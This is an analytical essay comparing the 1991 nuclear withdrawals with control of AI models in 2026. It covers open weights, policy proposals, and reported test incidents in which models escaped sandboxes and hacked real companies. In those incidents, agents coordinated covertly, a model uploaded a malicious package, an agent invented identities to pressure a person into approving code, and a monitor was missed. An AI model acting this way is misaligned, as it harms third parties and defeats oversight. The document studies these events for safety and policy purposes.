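As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people and organisations each hold a copy of a model, and that each has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, even though 99% is a very generous assumption. When the Soviet army had collected 99% of the warheads in a region, it had removed most of the danger there, but deleting 99% of a model's copies achieves very little if the remaining holders are willing to share, because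 anyone with a copy can make as many more as they like.

The hardware needed to run the largest models limits who can use them. A trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, or 500 at half a byte, which is far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Many users would have to rent servers, which the owner could shut down. But a user could move the model file to another provider, and a government or large company could buy its own machines. The limit does not apply to smaller models that fit on an ordinary computer.

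People who hold the weights can also retrain the model, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The download does not include the filters and monitoring that a developer runs on its own servers, so each holder decides whether to add something similar.

Open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Ergo about six. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The cybersecurity figure is more useful for judging the risk of break-ins, because a model can score well on general tests and still be bad at hacking.

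If these gaps persist, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withhold a given level of ability for only a few months before someone publishes weights that are about as good. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models in early December have roughly the hacking ability that closed models had in May or June. Closed models had by then already broken into real companies during tests. An open-weight model might not do the same unprompted, but someone could instruct it to, and no developer could stop them.

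The developer's inability to recall a copy is also part of the appeal. A hospital or foreign government that runs its own copy does not have to worry that an American or Chinese company will cut it off or change the model overnight. Amazon could not take Ergo back from a criminal or from a customer whose politics it disliked.

### Models that broke into real systems during tests

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack, often with the help of contractors. In a typical exercise, testers tell the model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. They usually switch off the filters that would block such behaviour in the public product, to measure everything the model can do. In the summer of 2026, several companies found that their models had entered real systems during these tests.

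OpenAI made the first disclosure, on 21 July. Its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment and had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that distributes AI models. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research later studied the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the break-in over several days on an unauthorised shared message board.

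Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. All four took place in tests built by the contractor Irregular. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

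The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued the attack. An unreleased research model broke into a company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

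Meta's incident also occurred in one of Irregular's tests. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported on 6 August that a Meta model had reached the internet and exploited a weakness in another company's service. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the test's fictional target shared its name with a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found published credentials in the other two. Google says the model stopped when it determined that the companies were real.

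The developers and testers kept custody of their models in all these cases, so these are losses of the second kind. It is less clear how much the models were at fault. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend), arguing that the models had reasonably believed what they had been told.

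By September Anthropic had changed its mind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing a narrow task. The best evidence comes from reruns in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's good behaviour also looks partly lucky, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

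Google told reporters that it did not consider Gemini's behaviour misalignment and that it had caused no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Gemini did stop, which counts in its favour. But Google's conclusion deserves some caution because it resembles the one that Anthropic reached in July and abandoned after weeks of closer study.

OpenAI's models had to break out of a closed environment, so an open internet connection cannot explain every case. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests, but some Anthropic and OpenAI models still took actions it had not authorized. One agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

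Anthropic suspects that training contributed to the incidents, because a model can learn during training to earn rewards by cheating. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, which Anthropic's public models did not do to the same degree. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents. Anthropic also looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one.

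The incidents also had important limits. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done, though OpenAI's agents did coordinate. People had assigned the models to break into computers, and the models overreached in doing so. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

### What the companies stopped and what they kept running

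Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company later paused its higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models for several weeks, and that some were still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic resumed the hacking tests after adding a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to isolate their environments, state clearly which targets are allowed, and monitor each run as it happens.

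In their statements about the incidents, none of the companies mentioned withdrawing a released model. Anthropic did not withdraw Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour had worried it most. At the end of August, selected partners still had access to the model without the usual hacking safeguards, and Anthropic was writing rules for those partners. When Anthropic's researchers later recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

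Anthropic argues that its public models can stay available because they have safeguards that the test versions lacked. It found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that a separate filter, which checks autonomous actions in its coding product, would have blocked two of them. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on reasoning that described the surroundings as simulated.

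This is a reasonable case for leaving a hosted product running, and it resembles the argument that locks against unauthorized use made it safe to leave American bombs at Incirlik. But those locks were on the bombs themselves, while many of Anthropic's safeguards are separate filters around the model. The partners using Mythos 5 without those filters had less protection, and the holder of an open-weight model with similar abilities might have none.

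The other responses were also directed mainly at the tests:

- **Google** made sure that the three companies knew what had happened and worked with Irregular on changes to its procedures.
- **Meta** opened an investigation and promised a report.
- **The AI Security Institute** declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it.
- **Irregular** said it had fixed the known problems and added safeguards.

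OpenAI came closest to giving up a model. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

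Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a sacrifice in a competitive market, but it was easier than a recall because the model had no customers to complain. OpenAI could also go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month. Neither article connects the cancellation directly to the break-in at Hugging Face.

In most of these cases the operators had no trouble stopping the models once they knew what was happening, but they had difficulty finding out. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents dated from April, and the fourth had happened in January, seven months before anyone noticed it. The runs had lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and had long since ended. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

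Developers of hosted models have good records to search, but nobody has comparable records of what people do with downloaded weights. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity. However, Anthropic's first search had missed an incident, and the company was checking its own conduct. It agreed to let METR investigate, initially for eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have.

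Switching off a model also would not have reversed its effects. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for about an hour before the repository's own security system removed it. Ending the test during that hour would have left the package online, and other people's computers would have continued to install it.

### The Maven system in the Iran war

The American armed forces use Palantir's Maven system to help find and choose targets. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Many officers were presumably working at once, so each may have had much longer than that to check a target. But senior commanders had little time to look at each one.

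One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

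Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, more than three months after the war began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on a strike. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the attack on the school, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). After the test incidents, by contrast, Anthropic could read step by step what its models had done.

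Amodei's statement does not settle whether Anthropic could have stopped Claude during an operation. A commander would have good reason to reject a system that its supplier could switch off during a battle. A developer can set conditions in a contract or decline to supply the next version, but these steps take effect too slowly to affect a particular strike. The armed forces can stop using a model, although they would need something to replace it.

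Maven does not clearly fit either kind of loss. The model had passed to other people, but lawfully and by agreement, and there is no public evidence that it acted against their intent. If the press reports are right, officers could formally refuse a target but relied too heavily on the system when deciding whether to do so. An off switch controlled by the developer would not have corrected this, but more time and better intelligence might have.

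The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use in the field. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive also calls for clear procedures for trained military operators, rather than the company that built the software, to switch a weapon's functions on and off.

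The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A system that recommends targets for people to approve falls outside that definition, no matter how many it recommends in a day or how long an officer spends checking each one before approving it.

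## Whether fear of losing control could restrain dispersed AI agents

After their models broke into real companies in 2026, AI developers mostly tightened their controls and kept their products running, much as Kennedy had dealt with the custody problem in Europe by ordering locks. In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev went further and gave weapons up. AI developers might likewise withdraw products if their situation were similar enough to that of the two presidents. Writers often compare AI with nuclear weapons, usually to argue for a treaty or for limits on development, but nobody seems to have published a comparison with the 1991 withdrawals, so critics have not tested the one below.

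### The conditions in 1991 and in 2026

| Condition | Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | AI models and agents, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what the holder gives up | low for shells and short-range missiles, higher for naval cruise missiles and aircraft bombs | high and rising |
| Substitute | accurate conventional weapons | an older model, or a competitor's |
| Counting and copying | outsiders could not count them; nobody could copy them | developers can track hosted models; anyone can copy open weights |
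| Recall by a central holder | possible while troops obeyed and trains could run | hosted models within hours; open weights never |
| Who bears the cost | armed forces that often wanted the weapons gone; Ukraine | the company that holds back, and its users |
| Visibility of a rival's restraint | withdrawals partly visible, destruction hardly at all | releases visible; training and internal use mostly hidden |

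The largest difference between tactical nuclear weapons and AI agents is their value. By 1991 the American army no longer needed nuclear artillery, and many naval officers wanted to get rid of nearly all their nuclear weapons. Companies, however, are racing to sell agents. Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's older apps. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. That figure is a sales pitch, but investors who believe even part of it will not want the company to hold back for long.

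Withdrawing AI agents would also be harder because the substitutes would often come from competitors. The army could replace a nuclear shell with a conventional one and still do its job. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it could keep selling the previous model, which made the decision easier. But if a company withdrew all its agents, many customers would switch to a competitor's. The company would lose their business, and the risk would move to the competitor.

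In 1991, estimates of the Soviet tactical nuclear stockpile differed by many thousands of warheads. This uncertainty was less serious than it sounds, because moving a warhead to a Russian depot removed it from Ukraine whatever the total was. Deleting a copy of an AI model's weights doesn't ensure that its holder no longer has the model, because they may already have made another copy.

A simple inequality helps to show how value, cost and a rival's response fit together. Suppose a government or company considers only its own interests. It should give something up when

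*V* < *H* × (*a* + *r* × *b*)

Here *V* is the value of what it gives up and *H* is the harm a disaster would do to it. Its own step lowers the chance of a disaster by *a*. Steps by its rivals would lower that chance by a further *b*, and *r* is the chance that the rivals respond.

For Bush, *a* was close to zero because nobody expected the United States to lose its own warheads, so almost all the benefit for custody had to come from the Soviet response. But *V* was also close to zero for the old shells, and *b* was large because thousands of Soviet warheads were at risk, so the offer was worth making even though Gorbachev might refuse. For an AI company, *V* is large, and *H* is capped because the company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much harm its model does to others.

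Suppose a delay would cost a company $1 billion and a disaster would cost it $100 billion. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of a disaster by more than one percentage point. If the company's own delay lowers the risk by 0.4 points, the company should not delay. But if each of three rivals has a two-thirds chance of following its example, and each rival's delay would also lower the risk by 0.4 points, the expected reduction is 0.4 + 3 × ⅔ × 0.4 = 1.2 points, and the delay is worthwhile.

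However, delaying is the company's better choice only if it causes the rivals to delay too. If they would delay anyway, the company's own delay still contributes only 0.4 points, and it does better by racing ahead. Each rival can reason the same way, so all of them may race even though all would be safer if they slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this prisoner's dilemma in July.

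A company that delayed only if its rivals did would need to know whether they had slowed down. Washington could do without inspections in 1991 because it was scrapping weapons its army did not want, but an AI company would be giving up something valuable. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. It proposes to publish how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides up its computing power. It also plans to let several outside organisations station evaluators inside the company, who could check such figures. If competitors did the same, each would know more about the others' restraint than Washington learned about the destruction of Soviet shells.

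### The case that fear could restrain

In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev each announced cuts to their tactical nuclear weapons without a signed agreement or inspectors. Competitors usually insist on an agreement and a way to check it before giving anything up. Bush prepared his announcement in about three weeks, and Gorbachev answered in eight days. Most of the weapons had left front-line units by the middle of 1992, partly because Washington feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons. If two governments could do that after 40 years of hostility, a few AI companies whose leaders publicly agree about the danger should be able to do something similar.

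Fear has already slowed two of these companies. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the start moved from November to January. Amodei said the main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This is the closest AI parallel to the fear for Soviet warheads, because the company was worried about theft and acted before anything had been stolen.

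OpenAI stopped work after things had gone wrong. Altman said the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own model training. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. It later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

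These delays set the companies back considerably. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If two companies are three months apart, six weeks is about half the lead. But the companies are the only source for how much the delays hurt them, and Anthropic had listed on the stock market less than two weeks before Amodei described its delay. The pauses affected training and testing rather than products already in use, so no customer lost an agent. No rival is known to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay.

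Amodei thinks companies can influence each other without an agreement, through the people they want to hire. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to get a job at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression. The approach also seems more likely to work for an inexpensive practice, such as publishing a risk report, than for a decision to stop selling agents.

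The proposal closest to Bush's method comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Bush also acted first and asked Moscow to follow. But he destroyed the army's shells regardless of what Moscow did, whereas Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible, if China seemed determined to race. A government can more easily accept a pause it can end at any time, but its rival has less reason to believe the pause will last.

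### The case against

American nuclear artillery shells were nearly useless by 1991, so Bush's decision to scrap them is poor evidence of what anyone would do with something valuable. Fear had less effect when the weapons were worth more to Washington. The United States kept about half of its naval weapons in storage and turned down Gorbachev's offer on aircraft bombs. It also apparently left bombs at Incirlik, though they had little military use. AI agents are far more valuable to their makers than those bombs were to the Pentagon.

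Defenders of restraint can reply that Bush removed the Tomahawks even though they were modern weapons. He kept the warheads but stopped deploying them at sea, and an AI company could make a similar partial sacrifice. It could keep its agents on the market but stop them from spending money without approval, or withhold its best hacking model from outside partners. This is the most promising form of restraint for hosted models. But customers want agents because they can act on their own. When demand for Muse grew, Zuckerberg asked for higher credit limits.

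Copying is a harder problem because nobody can recall published weights. Bush's offer worked because Gorbachev still had the power to order the warheads home. Fear could still influence a developer before publication, and perhaps it should do so more strongly, because publication can't be reversed. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so keeping weights private gains little time.

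A delay of a few months may still be useful if it gives a bank or hospital time to fix its software before a strong hacking model becomes free to download. Altman said on a podcast in July that the industry might have to slow down so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". This argument supports holding back a new model for a while, but it does not help with models that people have already downloaded.

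Many more people must also agree than in 1991. In October of that year two presidents could settle the matter, but Ukraine's president stopped the trains five months later. Six companies joined the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, and several developers outside any such group publish weights that anyone can alter. It helps that only a few companies build the strongest models, and that the chief executive of each can act without a parliament's approval. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits or human control within hours of each other. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the three had said similar things in September, and that eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

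Bush's advisers also faced a deadline in 1991. They did not know when Ukraine would leave the Soviet Union, but they could see that it would, and any warhead still there afterwards would be in another country. AI has no comparable deadline. The closest equivalent is full recursive self-improvement, when models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Many people calling for a slowdown think nobody should reach that point without preparation. But companies approach it gradually, as AI does a little more of their research each month, so there may never be a day when it is clearly time to halt.

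The evidence from 1991 therefore gives some support to the idea that fear of losing control could delay a new model or limit what a hosted agent may do. It gives almost no support to the idea that companies would withdraw successful agents, and it does not apply to published weights.

### Fewer holders instead of fewer agents

Between 1989 and 1992 the Soviet army moved thousands of warheads into fewer depots under one government. It then took many years to destroy the warheads it didn't keep. Fear of losing control explains the move much better than it explains the destruction, because Moscow scheduled the warheads for destruction in almost the reverse order of the danger they posed. If fear affected AI in the same way, people might use as many agents as before, or more, but fewer organisations would control them.

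Hosted models are the nearest equivalent of central storage, because a developer can monitor them and switch them off. A government could go further and require a licence to train or hold a powerful model, so that it would at least know who had one. The equivalent of a use lock would be weights that stay encrypted except on approved computers. The developer would have to encrypt the weights before they left its control, since anyone with an unencrypted copy can run it without permission. Even then, a holder with enough time and skill may eventually get past the encryption, which is the weakness Blair saw in the Soviet locks.

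Consolidation would help most against theft and misuse. With fewer holders, thieves would have fewer places to steal from, and a developer could cut off a customer who used an agent for crime. Consolidation would do little about a flaw in the model. Organisations that now use different models would share the same one, flaw included. The developer could correct the flaw for everyone, but only after noticing it.

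Support for consolidation is weaker than the warnings might suggest. In late July a group published an open letter in favour of open models, which Willison (2026) describes as an appeal to the long tradition of building on earlier technology. Anthropic did not sign it, and three days later published its own position, in which Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. But he also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He asked instead for action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Stopping this would keep advanced abilities in fewer hands, but people who already have weights would keep them.

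The White House accord also leaves the models where they are. The voluntary accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It most resembles the improved guarding of nuclear weapons that governments usually tried before they considered withdrawing them.

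The main objection to consolidation is that the remaining holders would become very powerful. Amodei raised it in January, when he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments because they control large data centres, know best how to use their models and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Karpf uses this argument against Amodei, whose company was winning the race when he asked to slow it down. Karpf thinks the public should respond by trusting him with less power, instead of letting the industry police itself. OpenAI's leaders share the concern, and write in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power.

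In 1992, sending every Soviet tactical warhead to Russia left fewer governments that could lose one, but Ukraine then had to trust a neighbour that held them all. A country or company that gave up its own copies of a model and relied on a hosted one would be in a similar position. It would depend on a foreign developer that could change the terms of access or withdraw it, and it would be unable to see what the developer did with the model internally.

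Outside evaluators could reduce this problem, as Ukrainian observers might have done if Russia had let them see the warheads. They could tell the public how a company was using its strongest models, but they would not stop it from raising prices or favouring its own government. Consolidation is more likely than large-scale withdrawal because the companies that would have to act would gain from consolidation. Outsiders should therefore be suspicious when those companies recommend it as a safety measure.

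### Proposals that rest on loss of control

The appeals made in 2026 can be used to test these arguments because the people behind each one said what they feared. Fear of losing control was most prominent in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of AI companies published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and broken into outside companies. The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). More than 1,100 people signed at first, and Willison gives the number as 1,324 in early August.

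The AI workers who signed the open letter wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed this aim and said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues for preparing early because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate will be too late or will have to use much worse methods. The history of 1991 partly supports him. Bush and Gorbachev improvised their withdrawals successfully, but they had not prepared any way of counting warheads, and nobody managed to add one afterwards.

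Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, based their proposal of 30 November even more directly on human control. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They want AI companies to agree on limits on how capable such systems may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

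OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the fragments, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely fragments.

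OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in November. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's own curve, saying he was "responding in kind", and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This was a small unilateral-reciprocal measure, since each company released figures that AI companies rarely share and neither had signed anything. They gave up some secrecy but no products. Still, they exchanged the kind of starting figures that Washington and Moscow never gave each other.

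Kaplan doubts that perplexity would work as a limit. The score comes from pretraining, so it misses the capabilities a model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it learns by trial and error to write code or solve problems. A company could also manipulate the score, or stay under the limit and do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has reason to worry about a shift toward reinforcement learning, since it found that rewarding a model for cheating in training can lead the model to attack other systems.

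Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of closed models, a fixed limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure the result applies to closed models, partly because companies under a limit would try harder to improve their models in other ways.

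His study also shows that outsiders can measure perplexity themselves when the weights are public. For hosted models, they would have to rely on the developer or on an evaluator with access. Compliance would therefore be easiest to check for models with public weights, which are also the hardest to recall. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. A limit on future superintelligence would also do little about the agents people use today. Two days after publishing the proposal, OpenAI opened its Dots to many more subscribers.

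### Proposals with mixed or different grounds

Amodei's November plan rests only partly on loss of control. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded it, he listed losing control of AI systems beside their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The plan itself is an outline for legislation with five elements:

- **Risk assessments** that developers would have to carry out.
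- **Testing and auditing** by outsiders.
- **Evaluators** working inside the companies.
- **A speed limit** to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- **Pacing** of the most advanced models, with government power to block training or releases.

The speed limit addresses loss of control most directly. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one, so that people had time to examine it. Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shorter period Amodei would put into law. This gap is to be expected in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company can accept a long wait when the law imposes the same wait on its competitors but will keep the wait short if it waits alone.

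Amodei opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees, and doubts that a slowdown within the United States would be enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Amodei's September plan did include coordination with China, along with continued export controls. He also welcomed White House steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. The hotline is closer to the 1991 talks on warhead security than to the withdrawals, because it would help each side learn of the other's accidents without requiring either to give anything up.

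David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. He argues that a big company can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over one family of models, but that this would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. His objection is a serious one, particularly because the plan comes from one of the companies that could best afford it. Lawmakers could answer it by applying the rules only to the most advanced models, but the rules would then not cover dispersed ones. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that users can download and strip of their safeguards. It would therefore be hard to write a law that spares small developers and still covers dispersed models.

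Sacks prefers to discipline AI companies through product liability, without a system of government approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe chose a similar approach in 2025 and that its strict rules take effect on 9 December 2026. In the inequality, liability raises *H*, because a company has to pay for more of the harm it causes. That should make it more careful with hosted agents, whose maker is easy to find. Liability works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, or for a downloaded model that an unknown person has altered. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability and does not think complying with a new law should protect a company from lawsuits.

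None of this was law by early December. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Bush could order the armed forces to withdraw their weapons, but the American government does not own the AI models, and Amodei argues that only a law can bind every company.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts are the part most relevant to loss of control. None of the affected companies that Anthropic had reached by its first report had noticed the intrusion, so a warning from the developer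 may be the only one a victim gets. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the call, but Google and Meta, whose models had also entered real systems, did not, and neither did the United States or China.

China's draft export controls of 16 October stem mainly from its rivalry with the United States over technology, rather than from fear of losing control of AI. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But its concern is who gets the technology, and the reported terms don't address a model that acts against its operator's intent.

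The draft would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Foreign customers could keep using a Chinese model that runs in China, where its developer can switch it off, but might not be able to run it in their own countries. This would amount to consolidation, whether or not the ministry intended it. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is realistic, since Beijing cannot recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded. The simpler licensing would let Chinese developers keep publishing new weights.
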